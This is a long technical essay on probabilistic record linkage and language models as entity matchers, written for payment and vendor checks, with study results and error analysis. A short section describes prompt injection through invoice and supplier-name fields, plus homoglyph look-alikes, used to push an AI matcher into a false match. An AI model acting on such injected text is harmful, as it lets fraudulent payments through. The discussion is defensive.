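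Fellegi and Sunter proved that no rule using the same comparisons and keeping both error rates at the chosen levels sends fewer pairs to review than this one. They chose this goal because manual review is expensive. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the error rates are low, that the fields are good, or that the rule minimises the money lost through mistakes. It also assumes that the probabilities are correct, a condition that Winkler stressed in a later paper, but in practice somebody has to estimate them.

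### Estimating *m* and *u* without labels

If a company knew which pairs matched, it could just count how often each field agreed. Usually it doesn't, since finding the matches is the purpose of the exercise. Fellegi and Sunter proposed getting around this by solving equations based on how often different combinations of fields agree. Since Winkler's work in 1988, the standard method has been expectation-maximisation, as *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) explains. It alternates between two steps, starting from rough guesses for *m* and *u*:

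1. Using the current values, calculate for each pair *i* the probability *p*ᵢ that it is a match.
2. Recalculate *m* and *u* for each field, counting each pair partly as a match and partly as a non-match. If *a*ᵢ is 1 when the field agrees and 0 when it doesn't, then *m* = Σ*p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ*p*ᵢ and *u* = Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ)*a*ᵢ / Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

A pair with a match probability of 87 per cent thus counts as 0.87 of a match. The software repeats the steps until the values stop changing noticeably. The method works because true matches tend to agree on several fields at once and non-matches rarely do, so the pairs fall into two groups even without labels. But poor starting values can lead it to a wrong solution.

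The Ministry of Justice's *Training rationale* recommends expectation-maximisation only for *m*. Two random records from a large file almost never match, so Splink estimates *u* directly by counting agreements among millions of random pairs. To estimate the prior, the user writes strict rules, such as identical name and date of birth, that catch most of the true matches, and guesses what share they catch. The guess needn't be very accurate. If the user guesses 60 per cent and the true share is 80, the estimated prior is a third too high, which would raise the 87 per cent in the example to 90.

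The *m* values are harder to estimate, since a billion random pairs might include only a thousand matches. Splink therefore trains on blocks with a higher share of matches, such as pairs with the same first name and surname. Because those two fields always agree within that block, Splink can't estimate their *m* values from it and needs a second round with a different block, such as pairs with the same date of birth. In the sample data of 1,000 records, the two rounds converged after 12 and 11 iterations.

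A typical vendor file is too small and contains too few duplicates for this to work well. But a company that has paid thousands of invoices often has labels without realising it. If past invoices have supplier numbers, the company knows which vendor entry each one belongs to and can count how often the name, town and telephone number agreed. Splink can use an identifier that only some records have, such as a social security number, in the same way.

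The Ministry of Justice (2026) runs Splink every week on court, prison and probation data, with tens to hundreds of millions of records per dataset. It retrains the model only about once a year, because small changes in the data do little harm and a fixed model makes it easier to see when something else has gone wrong. Before adding a dataset, the team looks for default values, such as a placeholder date of birth or an "unknown" postcode, because they make records of different people agree. The published results are for analysis, and the team says operational uses usually need tighter thresholds and more manual review.

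A record check needs an answer within seconds, so matching records once a week is too slow. Splink's developers have been working on this, and Bond (2026), in *Splink*, reports a system for near-realtime matching that keeps up with continuous changes to the source data.

### Common and rare names

Using a single *u* for surnames assumes that every surname is equally common. In the example, two strangers share a surname with probability 0.01. If 5 per cent of the company's customers are called Müller, *u* for that name should be about 0.05, which lowers the probability of a match after full agreement from 87 to 58 per cent. For a name that one customer in 10,000 has, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent. Fellegi and Sunter already included such an adjustment, and Splink offers it as an option.

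The Ministry of Justice's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* notes that "Mohammed Khan" is a fairly common full name even where neither part is especially common, so it is better to adjust for the full name than for each part. It also notes a problem with misspellings. "Siohban" is extremely rare, but sharing it is probably not strong evidence that two records belong to the same woman, because two typists could have made the same mistake with "Siobhan". Splink lets users set a minimum *u* to keep such rare values from getting enormous weights. When two names are similar but not identical, Splink uses the frequency of the more common one.

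For very common names, even a full date of birth may not be enough to identify one person. According to Winkler's *Approximate String Comparator Search Strategies for Very Large Administrative Lists*, a national list in the United States can contain more than 30,000 people called John Smith, or about 1.5 for each date of birth.

Winkler's St Louis data give an idea of what each refinement contributes. With the share of false matches held at roughly 0.2 per cent, he counted how many true matches the program found by itself and how many it left for clerks:

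| Method | Found automatically | Left for clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed weights, exact comparison | 310 | 9,344 |
| Estimated *m* and *u*, exact comparison | 7,899 | 1,863 |
| The same, with the Jaro comparator | 9,276 | 545 |
| Expectation-maximisation, with the Jaro comparator | 9,587 | 271 |
| Winkler's comparator and new weight adjustments | 9,639 | 215 |
| Name frequencies and some dependence between fields | 9,801 | 52 |

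Good estimates of *m* and *u* made by far the biggest difference, followed by the string comparator. By the last row, the roughly 400 matches lost to blocking far outnumbered the 52 left for clerks. Winkler acknowledges that the data were favourable because the records had many fields, including address, age and telephone number.

### When fields depend on each other

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent both among matches and among non-matches. *Training rationale* says this is "rarely true in practice". For example, Resnick points out in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* that two different people who share a first name are more likely to share a surname too, because both names vary with ethnicity.

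Dependence between fields makes the software count the same evidence twice. Suppose the customer database also holds the telephone area code, and the town always determines it. If the town agrees, agreement on the area code adds no information, but the software still adds another 4 units of weight, which raises the probability from 87 to 99 per cent. If both disagree, the software counts the disagreement twice, and the probability falls from 8 to 2 per cent. The ranking of the candidates may still be right, but the probabilities are too extreme, so pairs that belong in the review band fall outside it.

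Fellegi and Sunter expected their method to be fairly robust if the records contain enough identifying information. Later evidence mostly supports them. An earlier version of Binette and Steorts' review, *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), describes a comparison in which modelling the dependence between fields improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. A check that has only a name and a town has little evidence to tell people apart, so it is the kind of case where modelling the dependence helped.

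When two fields overlap, the simplest remedy is to drop one or combine them into a single comparison. For larger datasets, *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage* (Daggy, Xu and colleagues, 2013) shows how to find the important dependencies with a plot and add them to the model.

### When somebody copies the fields

The estimate of *u* comes from pairs of records that belong to different people but agree by chance. Fellegi and Sunter allow users to reuse weights on new files only if the processes that produce the records haven't changed. The method can do badly when those processes change. In *CVPL* (2026), a study of data that their owners had altered to protect privacy, the model linked far too many records, and in one test only 13 per cent of its first choices were correct.

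An impostor who knows a customer's surname, town and birth year, perhaps from social media, can deliberately put all three into a request. Each field then agrees with probability 1 even though the request doesn't come from the customer. The weight for the surname becomes log₂(0.9/1), or −0.15, instead of +6.49, and the three fields together contribute about −0.5 instead of +16. The total is slightly negative because a genuine customer is more likely to make a mistake than a careful impostor is.

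If one address-change request in a hundred comes from such an impostor, and the check accepts only requests that agree with the record on all three fields, every impostor passes but only 68.4 per cent of genuine customers do. Fraud then makes up about 1.5 per cent of accepted requests, compared with 1 per cent of all requests. As with address poisoning, a better comparator wouldn't help, because the copied details match the record exactly.

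Adding weights can even hide a mismatch in the one field that reveals the fraud. Suppose a forged invoice copies the supplier's name, street and tax number but gives the fraudster's bank account. If genuine invoices show the account on file 97 per cent of the time, a different account lowers the score by only about 5 units (log₂ 0.03 ≈ −5). Agreement on the name alone could easily offset that. A payment check should therefore keep the account number out of the sum and stop the payment whenever it differs from the one on file.

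Copying can also happen without an attacker. If an agent picks the wrong Müller GmbH in the vendor file and then takes the town and tax number for its tool call from that entry, these fields will agree no matter which entry it picked. They count as evidence only if they come from the invoice or another source outside the vendor file.

Whether a field keeps its weight depends on whether an impostor can supply the right value and still profit:

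| Evidence | Against an honest mix-up | Against an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and tax number | strong | almost none, since genuine invoices show them |
| Birth year and home town | moderate | little, since many people publish them |
| Purchase order number | strong | strong, until the impostor reads the company's or the supplier's email |
| Bank account on file | strong | strong, since copying it would send the money to the real supplier |
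| Confirmation by calling the number on file | strong | strong, unless the impostor has already had the number changed |

Unlike most fields, the bank account number keeps its weight in a payment check even when it isn't secret, because a fraudster who copies it gains nothing. This doesn't hold when the request is to change the account, since the new number isn't on file and the old one may be printed on every invoice. The company then has to confirm the change by telephone or another separate channel, and it should protect changes to the telephone number just as carefully.

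## Language models as matchers

Probabilistic matching measures how well two strings agree, so it can't detect that "SYMC" on an invoice means Symantec. A language model often can, because its training text included stock tickers, brand names and their owners. It also works without estimates of *m* and *u*, and usually without labelled examples from the company's own files. But its answers can depend on factors unrelated to the two records, such as the wording of the question.

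### Asking for a verdict

To compare two records, the software serialises each one by writing its fields out as a line of text, then puts both lines into a prompt with a question. *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (Peeters, Steiner and Bizer, 2023) gives an example with two shop listings for a video recorder, the Night Owl Zeus-810. One listing mentions a hard drive and a price of 773.82, while the other mentions eight cameras and a price of 676.63. The prompt contains the question "Do the two entity descriptions refer to the same real-world entity?" and an instruction to reply with yes or no, to which GPT-4 responded "Yes."

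Most studies of such matchers report an F1 score. This combines precision *P*, the share of declared matches that are true, with recall *R*, the share of true matches that the matcher finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Peeters and his co-authors tried ten prompts on six datasets of products and publications. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, had an average F1 of 85.4 per cent when asked whether two descriptions "refer to the same real-world product" (or publication), but 33.7 per cent when asked whether they "match". GPT-4's averages varied much less across the ten prompts, from 81.1 to 89.5 per cent.

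The older approach was to train a smaller language model on thousands of labelled pairs. Ditto, a system from 2020, is the usual example:

| Dataset | GPT-4, no training | Ditto, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| WDC Products | 89.6 | 84.9 |
| Abt-Buy (products) | 95.8 | 91.3 |
| Walmart-Amazon (products) | 89.7 | 86.4 |
| Amazon-Google (software) | 76.4 | 80.1 |
| DBLP-Scholar (publications) | 89.8 | 94.3 |
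| DBLP-ACM (publications) | 98.4 | 99.0 |

The comparison slightly overstates GPT-4's performance, because each of its scores comes from the prompt that did best on that test set. But Ditto is now mainly of historical interest. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared matchers on nine datasets. Ditto averaged 73.2, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 82.0 without fine-tuning. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run itself, averaged 87.7.

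At August 2024 prices, one GPT-4 verdict cost about 0.47 cents, so comparing a payee with all 5,000 entries in a vendor file would have cost nearly 24 dollars. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored almost as well on WDC Products (88.9) and would have made the same comparisons for only 15 cents. Each verdict took about half a second, though, so 5,000 in a row would take 38 minutes. A payment check therefore has to shortlist candidates with a faster, cheaper method first, which may exclude the right one.

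### One pair at a time or a whole list

Once there is a shortlist, the model can look at more than one candidate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Match, Compare, or Select?*, tested three ways of doing this on eight datasets. They took 400 records from each dataset, 300 of them with a true match, and retrieved ten similar candidates for each record. In matching, the model gives a separate yes or no for every candidate. In comparing, it sees two candidates at a time and picks the closer one, then gives a yes or no on the overall winner. In selecting, it sees the whole list and picks one entry.

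With GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Strategy | Average F1 | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 67.8 | 0.46 |
| Comparing | 84.4 | 1.21 |
| Selecting | 82.3 | 0.17 |
| A smaller model keeps the best four, GPT-4o-mini selects | 86.4 | 0.09 |

A list shows the model which details distinguish the candidates, such as the word "Holding" when Mueller GmbH, Müller Holding GmbH and Muller Ltd appear together. But selecting from a list assumes that at most one candidate is right, which fails if the vendor file contains duplicates. The prompt also needs a "none of the above" option, or the model has to choose a candidate even when the payee isn't on file. Accuracy also varied with the position of the right record in the list, which is one reason a shorter list helps.

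GPT-4o-mini scored 81.4 on Abt-Buy with the matching strategy in Wang and colleagues' tests, while *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) reports 94.8 for the same model and product catalogues. The prompts differed, and Shrestha's pairs were easier. Half of them were true matches and the rest involved random products, whereas Wang and colleagues used the most similar candidates, and at most 300 of their 4,000 pairs were true matches. A simple word-overlap rule scored 95.0 on Shrestha's pairs, about the same as the model. A record check that has to choose among similar suppliers is much closer to Wang and colleagues' test.

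### New entities and similar names

Language models keep most of their advantage when matching entities that weren't in any training pairs. When Peeters and his co-authors trained Ditto on one of the other five datasets and tested it on WDC Products, its score fell from 84.9 to between 29 and 49. GPT-4 avoided this problem because it had no such training. But fine-tuning can cause a similar drop. GPT-4o-mini's score on WDC Products fell from 81.2 to 31.5 after it was fine-tuned on publications from DBLP-ACM.

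Zhang and colleagues used two versions of WDC Products, one with 20 per cent hard cases, such as different products with very similar descriptions, and one with 80 per cent. No test product in either version appeared in the training data. From the easier version to the harder one, Ditto's score fell from 76.4 to 57.9, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 87.3 to 82.2 and the fine-tuned Qwen3's from 88.9 to 83.9. So the gains largely hold on hard pairs too. Neither study reports a separate score for pairs that differ in a single word or number, such as 12 mm and 19 mm label tape.

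Larger models aren't always safer. In one dataset, different items with the same title were more common in the test set than in the training set. On that test set, a Qwen3 classifier with 0.6 billion parameters scored 97.6 and one with 8 billion scored 85.0, because the larger model declared too many matches.

Results on matching products are only a rough guide to how well models match payees. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested matchers on pairs of records of people, firms and other entities from sanctions lists and public registers, using verdicts from professional analysts. The rule-based matcher that had been in production reached an F1 of 91.3, and GPT-4o reached 99.0. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because about 77 per cent of the pairs were true matches, so answering "match" every time would have scored 87.0, and a third of the pairs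 were matches that followed automatically from other pairs.

The rule-based matcher, which OpenSanctions had tuned to miss almost no true matches, accepted about 62 per cent of the non-matching pairs, while GPT-4o accepted about 4 per cent. The rules gave a score of 0.98 to two men on a Pakistani list who shared the name Khalid Mehmood but had different fathers and identity numbers.

A study of French suppliers comes closest to the Müller problem, and its results are much worse. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 266 companies from public procurement notices and used their official company numbers as the correct answer. The models saw only names, cities and postcodes, and had to decide whether a new record belonged to a company that already had one to sixteen verified records in the prompt.

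With one verified record, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 18.4 per cent of the right company's records and 4.5 per cent of those from similarly named companies. With sixteen, it accepted 87.6 and 36.8 per cent of the two groups respectively. The false-match rate rose by between 13.5 and 32.3 percentage points in six open models, and by 24.0 and 22.0 points in the more recent Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

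The extra records helped the open models somewhat, raising their AUROC from 70–72 to 75–80 per cent. But most of the change in their answers came from a greater tendency to answer yes. A supplier with many recorded spellings would therefore get a more lenient check than one with a single entry.

One wrong entry also makes another more likely. When one of four known records really belonged to another company, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 55.1 per cent of that company's other records, compared with 30.8 per cent when all four were genuine. Saving every accepted name as an alias carries the same risk.

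For 61 of the companies, one of the wrong records had exactly the same name as a verified one, so reading the names better could not have solved all these cases. In a second dataset, with full addresses of Czech and Bulgarian companies, one record was usually enough to identify the company, and leniency did not grow.

### Is the verdict stable?

A language model rarely changes its answer when asked the same question again, but this consistency is not enough for a record check. Shrestha ran 200 pairs five times each, with a setting that allows some randomness, and 99 per cent of the pairs got the same answer every time.

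A model's judgment of whether two records match should not depend on their order. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested a Qwen model on 601 facts with names in Latin and Devanagari script. With Hindi and Marathi prompts, swapping the two names raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points, so at least that share of answers changed. Software can query the model in both orders and treat the match as uncertain if the answers differ, though this doubles the number of queries.

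Verdicts on three records should also be transitive: if A matches B and B matches C, then A should match C. *TransClean* (2025) uses violations of this rule to find false matches without labelled data. We found no measurement of how often prompted language models break it, but Han and colleagues measured a related inconsistency. When Mistral-24B compared each record with sixteen known records together, it accepted 24.1 per cent of the records that belonged to the wrong company. When it compared each record with the same sixteen one at a time, it found at least one match for only 7.3 per cent of them.

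A yes or no has no room for a review band, so the software needs a score. It can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes", but many commercial models don't reveal this. Even when available, the score may not mean what it seems to. The usual test sorts predictions into bins by score and calculates the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) |*s*ᵦ − *r*ᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ of the *N* predictions fall into bin *b*, *s*ᵦ is their average score and *r*ᵦ is the share that are true matches. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, found errors of only about 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model. But nearly all its scores were very high or very low, so the average says little about the middle, where a review band would lie. In the worst bin on Abt-Buy,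 the gap was 93 points.

Current models can give even more extreme probabilities. With sixteen known records, Qwen2.5-32B gave 12.4 per cent of the wrong companies' records a probability that rounded to 1, so any threshold on the rounded probability that rejected them would have rejected every record. Han and colleagues used the model's raw outputs to recover the differences lost in rounding. In a simulation, they then set one threshold per model from labelled data. For five of the six open models, this raised recall by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 with no detectable loss of precision.

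When no probability is available, software can ask the model the same question several times and send cases with mixed answers to a person. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) points out that this method misses answers that are wrong every time. GPT-4o-mini answered so consistently in Shrestha's test that the method could miss many errors.

A model update can change the matcher even if the company doesn't change its own code. With one of the ten prompts, the average F1 was 87.9 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 55.8 for GPT-4o from August 2024. When the prompt also required a yes or no, the scores were 87.9 and 85.0. Part of the drop may come from how the answers were phrased, because the software counted any answer without the word "yes" as a rejection.

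In the sanctions data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 4 per cent of true matches and Claude Opus 4.5 missed 8 per cent, although overall capability had improved. These figures compare two separately named models, and we found no measurements of what happens when a model is silently updated under the same name. A company can stay on one model version and rerun a set of labelled pairs on a new version before switching.

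The last requirement is a reason that someone can audit. Peeters and his co-authors asked GPT-4 to list the attributes it had compared, with an importance and a similarity score for each. For the Night Owl recorders, GPT-4 gave the most weight to the recorders' model name and counted the missing hard drive slightly against a match. Its similarity scores correlated with standard string measures at 0.73 to 0.85. This makes the explanations useful for finding errors, but GPT-4 wrote them after its verdict, so they may not show what produced it. With a fixed rule, an auditor can rerun the rule and see the actual reason for the result.

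A second model that audits a match should judge the records without seeing the first model's decision, because seeing it makes the audit unreliable. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, had three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, score match decisions from 0 to 10. Reversing the displayed decision moved the score by more than 2 points in 53 to 99 per cent of pairs. Some movement is correct, since a wrong decision deserves a lower score. But the models' AUROC for telling right decisions from wrong ones ranged from 12 to 87 per cent, where guessing gives 50. When the models were shown only the records and judged the match themselves, their AUROC reached 93 to 95 per cent on medical terms, although most of the non-matching pairs were random and so fairly easy.

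### Text written by outsiders

Unlike a string comparator, which only compares characters, a language model reads a supplier's name along with its instructions. Anyone who can write an invoice, fill in an address field or register a company name can therefore attempt prompt injection. A matcher that can only answer yes or no can't leak files or send email, but a false yes is enough to let a fraudulent payment pass the check.

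Limiting the length and allowed characters of each field leaves less room for injected instructions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds a step that converts submitted documents to a standard form before the model reads them, because instructions can also hide in formatting, whitespace and unusual Unicode characters. The conversion reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since an instruction written in plain letters survives.

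If a forged "Müllеr GmbH" contains a Cyrillic е in place of the Latin e, a byte comparison always finds the difference, but a language model may treat it as a spelling variation, especially if the prompt encourages tolerance. The standard prompt in the sanctions study describes name variations as common and instructs the model to answer "match" unless it finds a conflict. None of these matching studies measures how often models overlook look-alike characters. The software should therefore check the original string for mixed scripts and look-alikes before passing it to the model, and the model's answer should not cancel an alarm from those checks.

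### Letting a fixed rule decide

Background knowledge is the best reason to use a language model. In a second test, Shrestha asked whether 500 software listings named the right manufacturer. A rule that looked for the manufacturer's name in the product title had an F1 of 72.1, compared with 83.3 for GPT-4o-mini, which matched "SYMC Backup Exec" to Symantec. But the model also accepted wrong manufacturers when it lacked knowledge of the product or publisher. It may make the same mistake with an obscure company, such as a printing firm in Brandenburg that trades under a second name.

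Knowledge of other languages is a less dependable advantage. In the sanctions data, differences between Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic spellings were one of the two main sources of the language models' errors. The other was giving too much weight to small slips, such as a date off by one day. A language model also has no count of the Müllers in the vendor file unless the software supplies it, whereas a probabilistic score can use the frequency of the name.

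A fixed rule is safer than a language model for matching account numbers, tax numbers and product codes. In Shrestha's matching test, the word-overlap rule was right and the model wrong on 67 pairs, most of which had identical codes but different descriptions. Shrestha then told the model to give priority to codes. On a small sample, this fixed 28 of the 67 errors and broke only one of 50 other cases, but on all 2,194 pairs, F1 fell from 94.8 to 91.4. An instruction in a prompt only influences the model's verdict, so a rule that must always hold has to be in the program.

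A payment check can combine the two like this:

1. Ordinary code tests the payee's name for look-alike characters and searches the vendor file for candidates.
2. The model picks one candidate by its number, or none. The software rejects any answer that isn't on the list, so the model can't invent a supplier.
3. Fixed rules compare the account and tax numbers on the invoice with the chosen entry. Any conflict stops the payment, whatever the model answered.
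4. If there is no identifier to compare, the case goes to a person.

Suppose Mueller GmbH sends an invoice under the trade name "Nordlicht Druck". A string comparator would find almost no similarity between the two names, but a language model might propose the right supplier because the small print mentions Mueller, which could save the supplier a delay. The payment goes ahead only if the account number on the invoice matches the one on file for the proposed supplier, so it would stop if the model proposed Müller Holding GmbH instead.

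The company can also keep the model out of live payments. It can use the model to find possible alternative names for each supplier in old invoices, and have an employee confirm them against the company register. The live check then only looks for an exact match in the confirmed list, which takes almost no time and gives the same answer whichever model proposed the names. A supplier that starts using a new name would still have to wait until somebody confirms the name.

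## How often matching goes wrong, and where to set the threshold

Any check that scores a match needs a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets more correct payments through but also more wrong ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

The earlier example of 10,000 customers, matched on surname, town and year of birth, shows how the two measures move. Each row below lowers the threshold by one step:

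| Records the check accepts | Recall | Wrong customers accepted per search | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields agree | 68.4% | 0.1 | 87% |
| Also if only surname and birth year agree | 85.5% | 2.0 | 30% |
| Also if only town and birth year agree | 93.1% | 11.9 | 7% |
| Also if only surname and town agree | 96.7% | 16.8 | 5% |

In a hundred searches, the first reduction in the threshold finds 17 more of the right customers and accepts 190 more of the wrong ones. Only 8 per cent of the newly accepted records are correct, far below the overall precision of 30 per cent. A company considering a lower threshold should look at what share of the extra matches are correct, because the higher threshold already included the easy ones.

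### Why F1 is a poor guide

Most of the matching studies so far report F1. If *d* is the number of true matches found, *b* the number of false matches and *c* the number of false non-matches, then

F1 = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*).

False matches and missed matches count equally here. In a payment check, however, a false match may send 4,800 euros to a stranger, while a missed match leads to a phone call.

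Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions a day and 1 per cent target the wrong entity. The check rejects 3 per cent of the correct actions and accepts 2 per cent of the wrong ones. It blocks 297 of the 9,900 correct actions and 98 of the 100 wrong ones, and lets 2 wrong ones through. Its F1 is 98.5 per cent. Switching the check off would let all 100 wrong actions go ahead but raise F1 to 99.5 per cent.

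Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, raise a different objection. They show that F1 is also a weighted average of recall *R* and precision *P*:

F1 = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*P*, where *p* = (*c* + *d*) / (2*d* + *b* + *c*).

The weights in such an average should reflect what the user cares about. But in F1 they depend on the matcher, because the ratio of recall's weight to precision's, *p*/(1 − *p*), equals the number of true matches divided by the number of declared matches. F1 therefore gives recall more weight for a matcher that declares few matches, and precision more weight for one that declares many. Hand and Christen compare this to measuring one person in centimetres and another in inches.

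Suppose two checks each face 100 true matches. The first finds 90 of them and makes 30 false matches. The second finds 72 and makes 4 false matches. Both have an F1 of 81.8 per cent, but F1 gives recall a weight of 45 per cent for the first check and 57 per cent for the second. If a false match costs 4,800 euros and a false non-match costs 40, the first check's errors cost 144,400 euros and the second's cost 20,320. Christen, Ziyad and Nanayakkara warn in *Consistently evaluating data linkage classification results* that people can choose the worse classifier because very different outcomes can produce the same score.

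Plain accuracy is no better, because nearly all pairs in a large database are non-matches, and a program that never declares a match can be right 99.99 per cent of the time. Hand and Christen suggest comparing matchers at thresholds where they all declare the same number of matches. They also want researchers to report the weight they gave each measure. A company choosing a check can skip the single score and compare the number of errors of each kind, multiplied by what an error of that kind costs.

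### False links in historical records

Economic historians have been able to measure matching errors with unusual openness because old census records are public. In *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2020) tested several widely used methods on the birth certificates of 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina. Each method had to find the boys in the 1940 US census by name, age and state of birth.

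The researchers already had links that trained people had made by hand. Where a program chose a different person, two reviewers saw the program's choice, the hand-made link and other close candidates, without knowing which was which. A link counted as false if the reviewers rejected it:

| Method | Boys linked | Links that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon names only | 28% | 25% |
| Unique match on phonetic name and age | 42% | 32% |
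| Regression trained on data from Iowa | 52% | 34% |
| Regression trained on these birth certificates | 52% | 29% |
| Expectation-maximisation, lenient threshold | 46% | 37% |
| Expectation-maximisation, strict threshold | 28% | 15% |

The last two rows show the same method at different thresholds. The lenient setting linked another 18 per cent of the boys, but only about 5 of those 18 points were correct, so roughly seven in ten of the extra links were false. The first and last rows meet Hand and Christen's condition for a fair comparison because both methods linked 28 per cent of the boys. Of the two, the strict statistical method made far fewer mistakes.

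Converting names to phonetic codes tended to increase both false links and missed links, rather than trading one for the other. One version of a common code treats John and James as identical, which creates false links. It also creates ties between candidates, which lead to missed links if the program leaves tied candidates unlinked. Some researchers keep tied candidates instead, and this raised the error rates by another 55 to 79 per cent.

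The reviewers might have been wrong, so Bailey and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which they knew every correct link. They added misspellings, swapped names and rounded ages to real records. Between 11 and 33 per cent of the links the methods made were still false. In a third dataset, of Union Army veterans whom genealogists had traced, the range was 10 to 24 per cent.

Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Automated Linking of Historical Data*. They found that several automated methods had false positive rates below 5 per cent, and that conservative rules reduce false links but also produce fewer matches. All five researchers had helped to develop methods that Bailey's team tested, so they had a stake in the answer, but they also knew how to use the methods well. The studies agree that reducing false links means losing some matches,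 but disagree about how good the best setting is. The same method's error rate differed even among Bailey's three datasets, so a company has to measure the rate on its own vendor file rather than take one from either paper.

False links do different damage in research and in payments. Bailey and colleagues found that linking errors weakened the estimated relationship between fathers' and sons' incomes by up to 29 per cent. Economists can sometimes correct such an estimate, but a company that has paid the wrong supplier has to get the money back.

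### Who gets missed

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Bailey and colleagues report that a cautious University of Minnesota project, which matched people between the 1870 and 1880 censuses, linked 12 per cent of native-born whites, 6 per cent of African Americans and 3 per cent of foreign-born whites. Some of the gap may come from the records rather than the matching, for example because census takers missed some people or misspelled their names more often.

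The artificial dataset helps to separate the two explanations because the researchers had removed 15 per cent of the boys at random. Death and emigration therefore could not explain why certain kinds of boys were missing from the results. Every method still linked some kinds of boys more often than others, and most were less likely to link boys with many siblings. In the veterans' data, nearly all the methods were more likely to link men whose mothers were born in the United States.

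Changes of name and address are a more obvious problem. Bailey's team left out girls because most women then changed their surname when they married, which made them hard to find as adults. Early historians looked for people in the same town ten years later and missed everyone who had moved away. A record check that relies on surname and address would have trouble with people who change either one, and with companies that change their name or office.

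In the daily example, the check rejects 3 per cent of correct actions on average. The rate could be 2 per cent for nine-tenths of the suppliers and 12 per cent, or about one invoice in eight, for the rest, perhaps those whose names the company has transliterated from another script. Lowering the threshold for everybody would help these suppliers but let more wrong payees through. It would be better to measure the rates by group and ask the affected suppliers for a company number or another identifier.

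### When true cases are rare

In the daily example, 297 of the 395 blocked actions are correct. The check rejects only 3 per cent of correct actions, but three out of four alarms are false because correct actions far outnumber wrong ones. If the share of actions that are wrong fell to 0.1 per cent, the same check would block about 310 actions, of which 10 would be wrong. A reviewer would see one real error in every 31 or so alarms, and might well get used to pressing "approve".

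Wrong actions that the check approves are harder to count than false alarms. Reviewers see the blocked actions, and suppliers complain about late payments, but the two wrong actions are hidden among 9,605 approved ones. A random sample of 500 approvals has only about a 10 per cent chance of including either. Even if an auditor found all 100 wrong actions, 2 of them accepted, the true rate at which the check accepts wrong actions could plausibly be between 0.2 and 7 per cent.

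Recent test results need the same correction. GPT-4o's F1 of 99.0 in the 2026 sanctions study by Smith and colleagues was measured on data where most pairs were true matches. If only one pair in a hundred were a true match, as might happen when a bank screens its customers, the same error rates would give a precision of about 20 per cent. Precision would also be lower in the 2026 French supplier study by Han and colleagues. If one candidate in ten belonged to the right company, Qwen2.5-32B's precision would be about 31 per cent with one known record and 21 per cent with sixteen.

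### How the size of the register matters

As the customer example showed, false matches become more frequent as the trusted record grows: at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a million records produce about 10. If *f* is the rate and *N* the number of records, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

or about 5 per cent in a vendor file of 5,000 suppliers and more than 99.99 per cent in a register of a million people. A company that tests its check on a small sample of the register will therefore get an answer that is much too optimistic.

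In a big enough register, even a strong match can be a coincidence. Good Authority's *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly find thousands of duplicate registrations* describes eight different people registered to vote in the United States as Mike Pence, all with the same year of birth as the former vice president.

Matching on full date of birth as well as name prevents many false matches, but in a large set of records many remain. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, examined about 104 million votes from the 2012 presidential election. They found 763,133 pairs of votes with the same first name, last name and date of birth, and estimated that only about 21,700 were one person voting twice and the other 740,000 or so were coincidences. The chance that two random voters share all three fields is only about 1 in 7 billion, but 104 million records form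 more than 5 quadrillion pairs.

A record check is usually easier, because it looks up one person instead of comparing everyone with everyone. On the same figures, a random voter has about a 1 in 70 chance of sharing all three details with another voter.

### Crosscheck's voter lists

Goel and colleagues studied the Interstate Crosscheck Program, in which a group of American states pooled their voter registers to find people who had registered in more than one state. The program sent each state a list of its registrations that matched one in another state on first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million records and flagged more than a million.

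The researchers obtained Iowa's list of 100,140 pairs from that year. For 34,900 of them, both states knew the last four digits of the voter's social security number, and the list showed whether the digits agreed. Since two different people would share these digits only once in 10,000 cases, agreement almost certainly meant one person with two registrations. The researchers then looked up who had voted:

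| Registration used to vote in 2012 | Same digits | Different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the older one | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the newer one, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |

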